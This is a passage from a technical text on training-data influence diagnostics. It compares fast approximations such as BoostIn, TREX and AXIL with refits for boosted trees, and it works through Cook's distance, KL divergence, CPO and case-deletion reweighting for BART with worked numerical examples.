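In this formula $\ell$ is the loss on the test case, $f_t(x_e)$ is its prediction after $t$ trees, $\eta$ is the shrinkage factor and $\theta_t$ is the leaf value before shrinkage. For squared error without a penalty, each term simplifies to

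$$\eta \times (\text{error on the test case after tree } t) \times \frac{r_{t,i} - \theta_t}{k}.$$

The fraction is the same 1.5 as in the one-leaf example. A positive term means the observation pulled the test case's prediction towards the test case's actual response. If a test case with a response of 0 falls in that leaf, its prediction after the first tree is 1 and its error is −1. The outlier's term is then $0.5 \times (-1) \times 1.5 = -0.75$, which correctly marks the outlier as harmful.

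BoostIn takes only about $T$ steps for each pair of a training observation and a test case. It ignores changes to the splits, the finite size of a removal and the whole cascade, so it gives the outlier in the two-tree example a score of exactly zero for the fifth observation.

LeafInfSP, a simplified version of LeafInfluence, also drops the cascade. It is close to BoostIn but uses the loss derivative at the final prediction instead of at each step. If the final model predicts a test case exactly, that derivative is zero, and so is every observation's score for that case. BoostIn can still give non-zero scores because the test case had errors earlier in training. A drawback of measuring influence on the loss is that removing an observation with a LeafInfSP score of zero could still noticeably change the prediction.

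### TREX

TREX explains a simpler model that imitates the boosted one. It represents each observation as a vector with one entry for each leaf in the ensemble. The entry is $1/k$ if the observation falls in that leaf, where $k$ is the leaf's size, and 0 otherwise. TREX then fits a linear model to these vectors, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ on its coefficients $\psi$.

At the optimum of such a model, the prediction for a case $e$ splits exactly into one term per training observation:

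$$\hat y^*_e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, s(i,e), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y_i}, \qquad s(i,e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{same leaf in tree } t\}}{k_t^2}.$$

The similarity $s$ counts the leaves that two cases share, with much more weight on small leaves. Two cases that share a leaf of 5 observations and a leaf of 10 have a similarity of $1/25 + 1/100 = 0.05$. For squared error, $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the imitation model's remaining error on observation $i$. An observation's TREX score is the change in the test case's loss after subtracting that observation's term from the sum.

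Subtracting a term is different from removing the observation and refitting, because a refit would also change all the other $\alpha$ values. TREX also leaves out changes to the splits and anything in the boosted model that the imitation fails to reproduce. TreeSim is simpler still and uses only the similarity between two cases, with a plus sign if they have the same label and a minus sign otherwise.

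### The 2023 comparison

Brophy and colleagues compared these methods on 22 data sets, 14 for classification and 8 for regression, with four boosting libraries: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. They also included leave-one-out refits and SubSample, which trains 4,000 models on random 70% subsets and compares the models trained with an observation to those trained without it. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for the larger data sets, so the main rankings cover 13 smaller ones.

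In each of the five tests, a method ranked the training observations, and the researchers changed or inspected those at the top. In the first four, they then retrained the model and measured how much worse its predictions became.

| Test | Highest-ranked methods | BoostIn's result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove up to 2% of the data, chosen for one test case | LeafRefit | Similar rank; slightly the largest average rise in loss |
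| Change the labels of up to 2%, chosen for one test case | LeafRefit, followed by LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim | Below these four |
| Remove up to 50%, chosen for a group of test cases | BoostIn and LeafInfSP | Loss rose 2.2 times as much as after random removal |
| Randomise the labels of observations chosen for a group | BoostIn | Clearly first |
| Find wrong labels after flipping 40% of them | BoostIn and LeafInfSP | Slightly ahead of checking the worst-fitted observations first |

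BoostIn may have done worse in the label-edit test because an observation's weight differs from the effect of deleting it. Changing a label tests the weight, and TREX and TreeSim both use leaf similarity, which is close to that weight.

In the last test, inspecting the observations with the highest loss worked nearly as well as BoostIn, so the influence calculation added little to the residuals for finding wrong responses. High influence also doesn't show that a response is wrong. Sharchilev and colleagues removed all but 17 of the 169 readmitted patients aged 40 to 50 from a hospital data set. Those 17 then became the most influential group for test patients of the same age. Their records were correct, and removing them would have made predictions worse.

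The speed differences were large. These are the times in seconds to score every training observation for one test case:

| Data set | BoostIn | TREX | Leave-one-out | LeafInfluence | LeafRefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (1,030 cases) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 101 | 346 | 463 |
| Wine (6,497) | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2,763 | 11,419 | 14,549 |
| Bean (13,611) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4,194 | 70,618 | 132,503 |

BoostIn was between about 1,300 and 158,000 times faster than LeafInfluence across the 13 data sets, and typically about 10,000 times faster. These times include set-up, which the slow methods need only once for any number of test cases. LeafInfluence and LeafRefit took longer than retraining from scratch, which they are meant to avoid. Sharchilev and colleagues had found their own fast versions much quicker than retraining. Brophy and colleagues ran everything without parallel processing, which may account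 for part of the difference.

### Exact weights and a newer comparison

A more recent method extends the hat matrix to boosting. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, show that with squared error and fixed splits, every boosted prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses. Let $W_t$ be the matrix that replaces each observation's error with the mean error in its leaf of tree $t$. The weights after $t$ trees are

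$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \eta\, W_t\,(I - K_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $K_0$ gives every response a weight of $1/n$, because boosting usually starts from the mean response. Each tree adds a share of what the weights so far have failed to reproduce. The diagonal entries of the final matrix are the leverages.

Unlike forest weights, these weights can be negative. In the two-tree example, which starts from a prediction of zero, the outlier's weight in the prediction at the fifth observation is −0.031. Multiplying this by the outlier's response of 8 gives the drop of 0.25. Geertsema and Lu avoid building the full matrix by working backwards through the trees from one prediction. With 10 million observations and 100 trees, they calculated the exact weights for ten predictions in about two minutes. The result doesn't extend to boosted classifiers with the usual logistic loss, because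 their starting prediction is already a non-linear function of the labels.

A 2026 revision compared AXIL with BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence on 20 regression data sets, using LightGBM. The first test changed one response at a time and kept the splits fixed. AXIL's scores correlated perfectly with the resulting changes in predictions, compared with about 0.67 for TREX and 0.28 for BoostIn. But AXIL is defined as the exact effect of such a change, so the test shows only that the other methods measure something else.

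In the second, more demanding test, Geertsema and Lu removed the top-ranked 0.1% to 2% of the training data for each test prediction, retrained the model and recorded how far the prediction moved. AXIL produced the largest average change on 14 of the 20 data sets. Its largest lead was on Titanic, where the prediction moved by 14.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for TREX, 7.2 for BoostIn and 1.3 for random removal. However, at least two methods tied for first place within sampling error on 13 of the 20.

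AXIL's success is surprising because its weights don't measure the effect of deleting observations. It may succeed because removing 2% of the data often eliminates most of a prediction's neighbourhood, which the weights identify well. Success at choosing sets to remove doesn't show that the weights would rank the effects of single removals well.

This comparison is too limited to overturn the 2023 rankings. It covers one library and one loss function, and it measures changes in predictions, whereas BoostIn estimates changes in loss. It also omits LeafRefit and leave-one-out refits. The evidence on how well the shortcuts reproduce the effect of actually removing one training example still comes mainly from the 2018 and 2023 experiments, and it is discouraging. Brophy and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores correlated weakly with those of every other method.

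### Single observations and sets

Leave-one-out refits did only slightly better than random in the first removal test of 2023, although researchers often call them the gold standard because they account for split changes and measure the effect of a removal directly. To explain this result, Brophy and colleagues removed observations one at a time, following each method's ranking.

Removing the top observation in the leave-one-out ranking raised the loss more than removing the top observation in any other method's ranking. Removing the top two raised the loss less on average than removing the top one alone, and the loss then levelled off. Recomputing the rankings after every removal improved all the methods, but the loss still levelled off for leave-one-out, and BoostIn and LeafRefit overtook it.

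LeafRefit differs from a leave-one-out refit only in keeping the splits fixed, so any difference between their results must come from changes in the splits. Brophy and colleagues confirmed that removing a single observation changed which training observations shared leaves with a test case. A leave-one-out ranking puts observations at the top if removing them happens to change important splits, and the effect of removing several such observations together is not the sum of their individual effects.

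Removing two observations together can change a prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier tree with two yes-or-no inputs and nearly tied splits, two training observations with yes on $x_1$ and no on $x_2$ have responses of 1.1 and 1. Removing either one flips the split and lowers the prediction for such cases by about 0.7. Removing both lowers it by 0.81, far less than the sum of 1.39, because the split flips only once. A later removal can also push a split back towards its original position.

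Brophy and colleagues conclude that the fixed-structure assumption gives better estimates for groups, because it filters out the noise from split changes and favours observations similar to the test case. That is a fair conclusion about choosing sets, but it doesn't count against leave-one-out refits as a measure of one observation's influence. The refit measured the effect of the first removal correctly. The mistake was to assume that the observations with the largest individual effects also form the set with the largest joint effect.

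There is still reason to be cautious about single refits. If a split is almost tied, removing any of several ordinary observations may flip it, and an analyst might reasonably attribute that to instability in the tree rather than a fault in the observation. Random sampling during training also adds variation, so the analyst has to average the effect of a removal over repeated refits with and without the observation. But a shortcut that ignores changes in the splits can miss most of a suspect response's effect on a prediction. A sensible compromise is to shortlist observations with a fast method and then refit without each one, although the shortlist may omit observations that affect predictions mainly by changing the splits.

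Adding up the effects of single observations is also common outside tree models. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) differentiate a neural network's prediction through the entire training run, then sum the derivatives for a set of observations to predict the effect of removing that set. This assumes that small changes in the observations' weights change the model smoothly, which fails for trees whenever a split changes abruptly.

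### Outliers that hide each other

The measured effect of removing a single observation can also be too small. If the leaf in the worked example had a second outlier, so that its errors were 0, 0, 0, 8 and 8, its value would be 3.2. Removing one outlier would lower the value to 2, a change of 1.2, and removing both would lower it to 0. The second outlier therefore increases the total distortion from 2 to 3.2 but reduces the measured influence of the first from 2 to 1.2. First-order estimates are even lower, at 0.96 for each outlier.

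Leave-one-out influence can miss a pair of outliers completely if the trees isolate it. For example, if 20 observations are ordered along one input, with responses of 0 for the first 18 and 8 for the last two, a tree with no minimum leaf size puts the last two in their own leaf with a value of 8. If one of them is removed, the other still gets its own leaf with the same value. Each outlier therefore has no influence on the prediction there, even when measured by an exact leave-one-out refit, but removing both changes the prediction from 8 to 0.

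LeafRefit, LeafInfluence and BoostIn also give each outlier a score of zero, because neither outlier's response differs from the leaf's mean. Re-ranking after each removal doesn't help, since neither outlier reaches the top of the list. AXIL would show that the prediction depends on just two observations, each with a weight close to one half in a long boosting run, but not that their responses are unusual compared with the rest of the data.

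Averaging over random subsets can reveal the pair. In SubSample's 70% subsets, the second outlier is absent about 30% of the time, and in those cases the first one alone moves the prediction by 8. Its average effect is therefore about 2.4 instead of zero. This requires thousands of model fits, and a larger cluster of similar outliers would be harder to detect because the others would rarely all be absent. With ten such outliers, the other nine would all be absent from only about 0.002% of subsets.

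Refitting the model without each pair of observations is rarely practical, because 1,000 observations form 499,500 pairs. An analyst can instead group observations that share most of their leaves and remove one group at a time.

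## Three measures of influence for Bayesian tree ensembles

Refitting BART without each observation would mean running its sampler once per observation. Using the posterior draws from a single fit takes less computation. Some draws pass closer to a suspect response than others, and these differences provide information about what the posterior would be without that observation. In a 2021 workshop paper, Pratola and colleagues built two measures from such draws: a version of Cook's distance, and a divergence between the posteriors with and without the observation. In 2023 they added a third, based on the conditional predictive ordinate (CPO), which is the density that a model fitted to all the other observations gives to that observation.

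### Cook's distance for one tree

Take a single tree with $B$ leaves and hold its splits fixed. Observation $i$, with residual $e_i$, has a leverage of $1/n_i$ in a leaf of $n_i$ observations, and removing it shifts the prediction by $e_i/(n_i-1)$ at each training input in the leaf. The squared shifts add up to $n_ie_i^2/(n_i-1)^2$. Dividing by the noise variance and the number of coefficients, one per leaf, gives Cook's distance:

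$$D_i = \frac{1}{B} \times \left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma}\right)^2 \times \frac{n_i}{(n_i-1)^2}.$$

Pratola and colleagues calculate this distance for every posterior draw, using that draw's own splits, leaf values and $\sigma$, then average over the draws. In a tree with four leaves, an observation with a residual of $3\sigma$ has a distance of 0.70 if its leaf holds 5 observations and 0.02 if its leaf holds 100. The distance would be infinite for an observation alone in its leaf, but the usual minimum leaf size of 5 limits the last factor to 5/16.

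The formula treats a leaf value as a plain average, but BART's prior pulls every leaf value towards zero. If the prior standard deviation of a leaf value is $\sigma_\mu$, the leverage within one tree is $1/(n_i + \sigma^2/\sigma_\mu^2)$. For 200 trees and a noise standard deviation $\sigma$ equal to 5% of the response range, $\sigma^2/\sigma_\mu^2$ is 8. An observation in a leaf of 5 has a leverage of 1/13 in that tree instead of 1/5, so the formula overstates its influence through that tree.

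### From one tree to a sum of trees

A BART draw has many trees, so the simplest extension is to calculate $D_i$ for each tree and report the mean or the maximum. Each tree fits what the other trees leave unexplained, so the residual $e_i$ is the same for every tree in a draw. $D_i$ differs between trees only because they have different numbers of leaves and different numbers of observations in the same leaf as observation $i$. The maximum usually comes from the tree that puts observation $i$ in the smallest leaf.

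The maximum and the mean can differ greatly. Suppose a draw has 200 trees with two leaves each, and an observation with a residual of $3\sigma$ lies in a leaf of 250 observations in 199 of the trees and a leaf of 5 in the other. The maximum is 1.41 and the mean is 0.025. Neither measures how removing the observation would change the sum of all the trees, because both give the effect of refitting one tree while the others stay fixed.

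Pratola and colleagues get an exact answer from the supertree, the single tree that makes the same predictions as the sum of trees. Its leaves are the intersections of the original trees' leaves. They take the idea from *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees* (Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner, 2020), which expresses each BART draw as a sum of leaf values multiplied by indicators for boxes. Two inputs have the same prediction only if they share a leaf in every tree, because the chance that different leaf values add up to the same total is zero. The formula for one tree then applies, with the supertree's leaf count and leaf size in place of $B$ and $n_i$.

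A supertree can have more leaves than the original trees have in total, although Pratola and colleagues state that it has fewer, and typically far fewer. For example, three trees that each split once, on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ respectively, have six leaves in total, but their supertree has eight, one for each combination of low and high values of the three inputs. Eight is also the upper limit implied by a theorem in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023). By that theorem, a single tree needs at most $(s+1)^\ell - 1$ splits to reproduce how $\ell$ trees with $s$ splits each classify a data set, which here is seven splits and therefore eight leaves.

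The claim holds with only one input, because each new split then adds at most one cell. Two hundred one-split trees have 400 leaves and divide the line into at most 201 intervals. If half the trees split on a second input, the ensemble can make $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ cells from the same 400 leaves.

Fitted ensembles also have many regions. An example in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) has five trees that generate more than a thousand. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted the non-empty regions in random forests on several small data sets and found more than a million with only a handful of trees. Their trees were much deeper than BART's, but BART has 200 trees. Under its prior, about 110 of these have a single split. With five inputs, that is about 22 splits per input, so those trees alone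 can make up to $23^5$, or 6.4 million, cells.

With so many cells, most observations have a cell to themselves. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that nearly every nonempty region in ordinary forests contains just one observation. The supertree version of Cook's distance is infinite for an observation alone in its cell, however well the model fits it. For the few observations that share a cell, the factor $1/B$ makes the distance almost zero.

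The larger problem is that the supertree only approximately describes how BART fits data. As Chipman and colleagues note, a leaf value in a sum of trees is only part of the prediction. Each supertree cell's prediction is a sum of leaf values that it shares with other cells, so observations in other cells help to determine it.

Suppose the eight-cell example has one observation in each cell, and ignore the prior. Least squares on the three trees has four free coefficients (an overall level and one step for each input), so by symmetry each observation has a leverage of 4/8. Removing observation $i$ then shifts the predictions by amounts whose squares sum to $2e_i^2$. The formula for any one of the three trees, in which the observation shares a leaf with three others, gives only $0.44e_i^2$, while the formula for the supertree gives infinity.

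A simpler way to obtain the leverage is to divide the variance of the fitted value at $x_i$ across draws by $\sigma^2$. This is exact for fixed splits and a fixed noise level, and in a single leaf with a flat prior it gives $1/n_i$, as it should. The usual linear-regression formula for Cook's distance then applies, with the sum of the leverages in place of the number of coefficients. In BART the splits also vary between draws, so the result would be an approximation, but it would reflect the joint effect of all the trees without constructing the supertree.

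### The case-deletion weight

Cook's distance concerns only the fitted values. To follow the whole posterior, including the noise level, start from how the posterior depends on one observation. Let $\Theta$ stand for everything in a draw, $Y$ for all the responses and $Y_{-i}$ for all of them except $y_i$. Let $f(y_i \mid \Theta)$ be the density that the draw gives to $y_i$. Given the model, the observations are independent, so the posterior is the prior multiplied by one density per observation:

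$$p(\Theta \mid Y) = \frac{\pi(\Theta)\prod_{j} f(y_j \mid \Theta)}{m(Y)}.$$

Here $m(Y)$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The posterior without observation $i$ has the same form but lacks one factor, so dividing it by the full posterior cancels everything else:

$$\frac{p(\Theta \mid Y_{-i})}{p(\Theta \mid Y)} = \frac{m(Y)}{m(Y_{-i})} \times \frac{1}{f(y_i \mid \Theta)}.$$

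This ratio is the importance sampling weight. Its first factor is the same for every draw and can be dropped, so the case-deletion weight is $1/f(y_i \mid \Theta)$. Bradlow and Zaslavsky proposed using such weights to study single observations in Bayesian models in 1997. In BART the density is normal, and the weight is proportional to $\sigma\exp(e_i^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $e_i$ and $\sigma$ are the draw's own values. If two draws have the same $\sigma$ but miss the response by $3\sigma$ and $1\sigma$, the first gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of the second. Including the observation makes draws that fit it poorly rarer, and the weights reverse this.

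The cancellation requires the prior to be the same with and without the observation. BART's default prior can change slightly, because its scales depend on the responses. If the suspect response is the largest in the data set, the weights remove its factor from the posterior but keep the prior it helped to set. A refit without the observation would normally recompute that prior, so reweighting and refitting can give different results even with unlimited draws.

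### Divergence and CPO from the same draws

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Pratola and colleagues measure from the full posterior to the posterior without observation $i$. The constant in the ratio above, $m(Y)/m(Y_{-i})$, is the density of $y_i$ given all the other responses, which is the CPO. The divergence is therefore

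$$\text{KL}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_i \mid \Theta)\big] + \log\frac{1}{\text{CPO}_i},$$

where the average is over the full posterior.

The CPO refers to a model fitted without the observation, but the full-data draws are enough to estimate it. The posterior without observation $i$ must have a total probability of 1, so the average of $\text{CPO}_i/f(y_i \mid \Theta)$ over the full posterior is also 1. The inverse CPO is then the average of $1/f$. With $S$ draws, and $f_s$ for the density that draw $s$ gives to $y_i$, the estimates are

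$$\log\frac{1}{\text{CPO}_i} \approx \log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{f_s}\Big), \qquad \text{KL}_i \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f_s + \log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{f_s}\Big).$$

Suppose a response has densities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 in four draws. The inverse densities are 5, 10, 20 and 100, and their average is 33.75, so the log inverse CPO is 3.52. Adding the average log density, −2.88, gives a divergence of 0.64. If another response has a density of 0.01 in all four draws, its log inverse CPO is higher, at 4.61, but its divergence is zero because the draws have equal weight and reweighting them changes nothing.

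The log inverse CPO is therefore high when a response has low density under the draws, while the divergence is high when that density varies widely across draws. In the first case, the draw with a density of 0.01 accounts for 74% of the total weight. A few draws can dominate the average of $1/f$ even when the run is long, which makes both estimates least stable for the most influential observations.

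### Change and surprise in one leaf

A single leaf with known noise $\sigma = 1$ and a flat prior on its value is simple enough to solve exactly. Let the leaf hold $n$ observations, one of which has a residual of $e$. With all the data, the leaf value has a normal posterior with variance $1/n$. Without the observation, the centre of the posterior moves by $e/(n-1)$ and the variance rises to $1/(n-1)$. The divergence between these two normal distributions is

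$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{e^2}{n-1} + \log\frac{n}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

For the CPO, the remaining observations predict the response with a variance of $n/(n-1)$ and miss it by $en/(n-1)$. The log inverse CPO is therefore

$$\log\frac{1}{\text{CPO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{e^2n}{n-1} + \log\frac{n}{n-1} + \log 2\pi\right].$$

| Leaf size | Residual | Shift in leaf value on removal | Cook's distance | Divergence | Log inverse CPO |
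|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.81 | 1.14 | 6.66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 5.47 |

A residual of 3 in a leaf of 100 observations barely changes the leaf value, and the divergence is 25 times smaller than in a leaf of 5. The log inverse CPO falls only from 6.66 to 5.47. For that residual it never falls below 5.42, however large the leaf, because the response remains just as unexpected. The two measures rank observations differently. A residual of 1.5 in the leaf of 5 changes the fit more than ten times as much as a residual of 3 in the leaf of 100, but its log inverse CPO is less than half as high.

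Cook's distance behaves like the divergence, whose main term in this example is half of Cook's distance, apart from a factor of $(n-1)/n$. For fixed trees and a known noise level, the same formulas apply to a whole BART sum if the observation's leverage $h$ replaces $1/n$. The first term in the log inverse CPO then becomes $e^2/(1-h)$, the squared studentized residual, and the divergence contains the same quantity multiplied by $h$.

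The divergence and Cook's distance differ when the noise level is unknown. An outlier raises the estimate of $\sigma$, and the divergence includes that change. With $N$ observations, this adds roughly $(t^2-1)^2/(4N)$ to the divergence, where $t$ is the residual in units of $\sigma$. With 500 observations, a residual of $3\sigma$ adds 0.03 and a residual of $5\sigma$ adds 0.29, even if the observation has almost no leverage. Pratola and colleagues regard sensitivity to the whole posterior as the main advantage of the divergence. It is an advantage if the uncertainty intervals matter, but if only the predictions matter, the divergence may flag an observation whose removal would barely change them.

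### Whether surprise counts as influence

The CPO doesn't measure influence if influence means how much a fitted model would change without an observation. The literature often uses the word more loosely. For example, *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (2008) lists the CPO among influence measures, alongside the Kullback-Leibler divergence and changes in a parameter's mean.

The CPO still has practical advantages. It comes from a prediction made without the observation, so an outlier remains detectable even if it pulls the full fit towards its own response. For Penn State's point, which has a leverage of 0.97, the CPO would reflect the point's distance from the line fitted to the other three points, not its small residual. The CPO is also useful for finding recording errors, since a wrong response deserves attention whether or not it has moved the fit. In the simulations by Pratola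 and colleagues, it was the most reliable way to find responses that they had deliberately shifted.

But those simulations tested for surprising responses, and an observation can be influential without being surprising. In the savings data, ranking by CPO puts Chile well ahead of Libya, although Libya is more influential. Applying the fixed-model formulas to the published residuals and leverages, with responses measured in units of the noise standard deviation, gives a log inverse CPO of 3.6 for Chile and 1.9 for Libya, but a divergence of 0.11 for Chile and 0.43 for Libya.

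It is clearer to call the CPO a measure of surprise and to report it next to a measure of change. Pratola and colleagues also suggest combining it with Cook's distance, because the same rule can set a cut-off for both. A better reason is that an unexpected response with little influence hardly needs correcting, while an influential response may need checking even if the model fits it well. A second outlier in the same small leaf can still hide the first from all three measures.

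### Where to draw the line

None of these measures has an obvious boundary between ordinary and worrying values. One option is to flag the observations with the highest values, such as the top 2.5%. Pratola and colleagues object that this always flags something. In a data set of 500 observations with nothing wrong, it flags 12 or 13.

They prefer to choose a residual that an analyst would find worrying, either $2\sigma$ or $3\sigma$, and insert it into the formula for each measure. Cook's distance also needs values for the other two factors, for which they suggest either averages from the fitted model or fixed values. The fixed values are 1/8 for $1/B$, because a tree rarely has more than eight leaves under the prior, and 5/16 for the leaf-size factor, because a leaf usually holds at least five observations. These give cut-offs of 0.16 for $2\sigma$ and 0.35 for $3\sigma$.

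These fixed values combine an unusually large tree with the smallest possible leaf, and few trees in a BART fit resemble that. In the earlier example with 199 leaves of 250 and one leaf of 5, the maximum version of Cook's distance is too sensitive, because it exceeds the $3\sigma$ cut-off once the residual passes $1.5\sigma$. The mean version is not sensitive enough, since it doesn't exceed the cut-off until the residual passes about $11\sigma$. Averages from the fitted model seem safer because they would adapt the cut-off to the trees that BART uses.

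For an observation with low leverage and $\sigma = 1$, the $2\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ cut-offs for the log inverse CPO are 2.92 and 5.42. They don't entirely avoid the problem with quantiles. If the noise is normal and the model fits well, about 4.6% of residuals lie beyond $2\sigma$, so the $2\sigma$ cut-off should flag about 23 of 500 clean observations, more than the quantile rule does. The $3\sigma$ cut-off should flag one or two.

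Pratola and colleagues also describe a shortcut that avoids averaging $1/f$ by using the absolute value of the average log density. This can put observations in the wrong order when the noise is small, because the density can then be greater than 1 and its log positive. With $\sigma = 0.05$, as in their cubic example, the log density is 2.08 for a response that the model fits perfectly, 0.08 at a residual of $2\sigma$, and −2.42 at $3\sigma$. After taking absolute values, a perfect fit scores higher than a residual of $2\sigma$ and would exceed that cut-off. Using minus the log density would keep the order right in any units.

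The residual rule fails for the divergence. Pratola and colleagues report that its $2\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ cut-offs are almost the same. This is because, if the residual is exactly $t\sigma$ in every draw, the average log density contains $-t^2/2$ and the log inverse CPO contains $+t^2/2$. These terms cancel, and the remainder depends only on how much $\sigma$ varies between draws. The divergence measures how much the fit varies between draws, and giving every draw the same standardised residual removes that variation.

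Other Bayesian work sets the limit by comparison with a coin. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time is 0.223. de Freitas and Azevedo (2024), in *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models*, use about this value as a cut-off for regressions with skewed and heavy-tailed noise. *A Bayesian Proportional Mean Model Using Panel Binary Data* (2025) lists 0.223 along with cut-offs of 0.416, 0.3 and 0.562, which the same 80% coin gives for three other measures of the difference between the posteriors.

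In the one-leaf example, a divergence of 0.223 requires a residual of 1.3 in a leaf of 5 and 6.6 in a leaf of 100. A measure of change should behave this way. But the choice of an 80% coin is a convention, with no particular connection to how large a prediction error must be to matter.

*Bayesian influence diagnostics using normalizing functional Bregman divergence* (2019) also finds raw divergences hard to interpret and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. In its simulations, unaltered observations scored about $1/n$ on average in a data set of $n$ observations, which gives a reference point for other scores. The paper adds that how to read a score also depends on the number of influential observations, so a high score doesn't have a fixed meaning.

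### Infinite values

BART's minimum leaf size, $n_0$, causes a further difficulty. If an observation falls in a leaf that holds exactly $n_0$ observations, removing it leaves the leaf too small, and the tree is no longer allowed. A draw that contains such a tree has positive probability under the full posterior but zero probability under the posterior without the observation, so its case-deletion weight is zero. The divergence averages the log ratio of these probabilities, so one such draw makes it infinite. Pratola and colleagues therefore set their estimate to infinity if the observation's leaf is at the minimum size in any tree of any draw.

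They treat infinite values as a useful warning because these observations tend to lie at the edges of the data, in gaps or where the response changes quickly. The warning has some basis, since an observation in a sparse region often has high leverage. But whether it appears depends on how long the sampler runs. With 200 trees and 1,000 draws, each observation falls in 200,000 leaves. If each leaf had a one in 100,000 chance of being at the minimum size, and the draws were independent, the observation would score infinity in 86% of runs. With 10,000 draws, it would do so in practically every run.

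In theory the problem is worse, because the exact divergence is infinite for almost every observation. Some allowed tree puts such an observation in a leaf with exactly $n_0$ observations, and the full posterior gives that tree a positive probability, however small. A finite estimate means only that the sampler didn't visit such a tree.

The direction of the divergence causes the trouble. Suppose that removing an observation makes 1% of the draws impossible, and that the observation's density is the same in all the others. The divergence from the full posterior to the reduced one is infinite. In the opposite direction it is $-\log 0.99$, or 0.01, which fits the small change in the posterior. The distance in *Bayes Sensitivity with Fisher-Rao Metric* (2014) is the same in both directions and can't exceed $\pi/2$, or 1.57. In this example it is 0.10.

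The CPO has no such problem as long as at least one draw remains possible. Draws with zero weight drop out, and the CPO is the number of remaining draws divided by the sum of $1/f$ over them. An analyst may therefore choose to call the CPO infinite, whereas the divergence is infinite by definition. Reporting the share of draws that removal makes impossible, along with the CPO from the rest, would be more informative because it would distinguish an observation that invalidates one draw in 10,000 from one that invalidates half of them.

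### Scoring data by the uncertainty that they remove

Unlike the measures so far, the score proposed by Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* does not, in its basic form, depend on an observation's response. It measures how much removing some training data increases the uncertainty about the model's value at a chosen query, an input at which the model makes a prediction. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a normal distribution depends only on the variance.

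They approximate a trained neural network by a Gaussian process. Let $v_x$ be the posterior variance of the fit at the training input, $v_*$ the variance at the query and $c$ the covariance between them. For a single training example, the information loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{c^2}{v_*(\sigma^2 - v_x)}\right).$$

In the one-leaf example, if the query is in the same leaf as the observation, $v_x$, $v_*$ and $c$ are all $1/n$, and the information loss is $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{n}{n-1}$. This is 0.11 in a leaf of 5 and 0.005 in a leaf of 100, whatever the residual. The same term appears in the divergence, where it reflects the loss of precision from having fewer data. The information loss has no counterpart to the divergence's $e^2$ term, which reflects the shift in the leaf value.

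Information loss is therefore close to leverage, but it refers to one chosen prediction. Ordinary influence scores often rank outliers and wrong labels highest. That is what someone looking for a bad response wants, but Tailor and colleagues, who want to credit training examples for reducing uncertainty, consider it a drawback. Information loss also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an example raised or lowered a prediction.

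In one of their experiments, information loss found mislabelled training images, but those images also had unusual inputs. The experiment added a small black-and-white patch to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, and gave those images wrong labels. For test images with the same patch, information loss ranked all 50 of the relevant altered training images in its top 50, while a leading influence-function method found about 6% of them. The shared patch made the altered images identifiable from their inputs. Ranking training images by how similar the network's internal features were to those of the test image found 98.5%. An observation with a wrong response but an ordinary input would have no such marker, so the experiment doesn't show that information loss would find it.

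One advantage of the score is that it applies directly to sets of observations. Adding up individual scores counts near-duplicates several times, whereas the information loss for a set accounts for their overlap. Two observations can have a high joint score even when each seems dispensable because the other is present, so the score could be used to find groups of observations that a prediction depends on.

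Tailor and colleagues tested the method on neural networks, and it would behave differently in BART. The responses influence where BART's trees split and how large $\sigma$ is, and therefore the posterior variance at a query. Removing a large outlier could lower $\sigma$ enough to reduce this variance, which would make the information loss negative. In the Gaussian approximation with a fixed noise level, removing data never reduces the variance, so the information loss can't be negative.

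## Reweighting posterior draws to remove an observation's effect locally

After a diagnostic flags an observation, an analyst will want to know what the model would predict without it. Refitting shows this directly but requires another run of the sampler. The analyst can instead estimate those predictions by reweighting the existing draws with case-deletion weights. A draw's case-deletion weight is one over the density of the observation's response under that draw. The simplest method, global reweighting, applies the same weight to a draw's predictions at every input.

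Bradlow and Zaslavsky (1997) developed the method for hierarchical models, in which the parameters of separate groups share a common distribution. They weighted the draws to delete observations one at a time and plotted how each parameter's posterior changed. In such models a response depends directly on only a few parameters, so the weights take little computation. The same is true of BART, where a response's density depends only on the leaves that hold the observation and on the noise level.

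Let $g_s$ be any quantity calculated from draw $s$, such as its prediction at an input $x$. With $f_s$ for the density that the draw gives to the suspect response, the global estimate is

$$\hat g_{-i} = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, g_s}{\sum_s w_s}, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{f_s}.$$

The weight is zero if removing the observation would leave any leaf below the minimum size. The weight for deleting several observations at once is the product of their individual weights.

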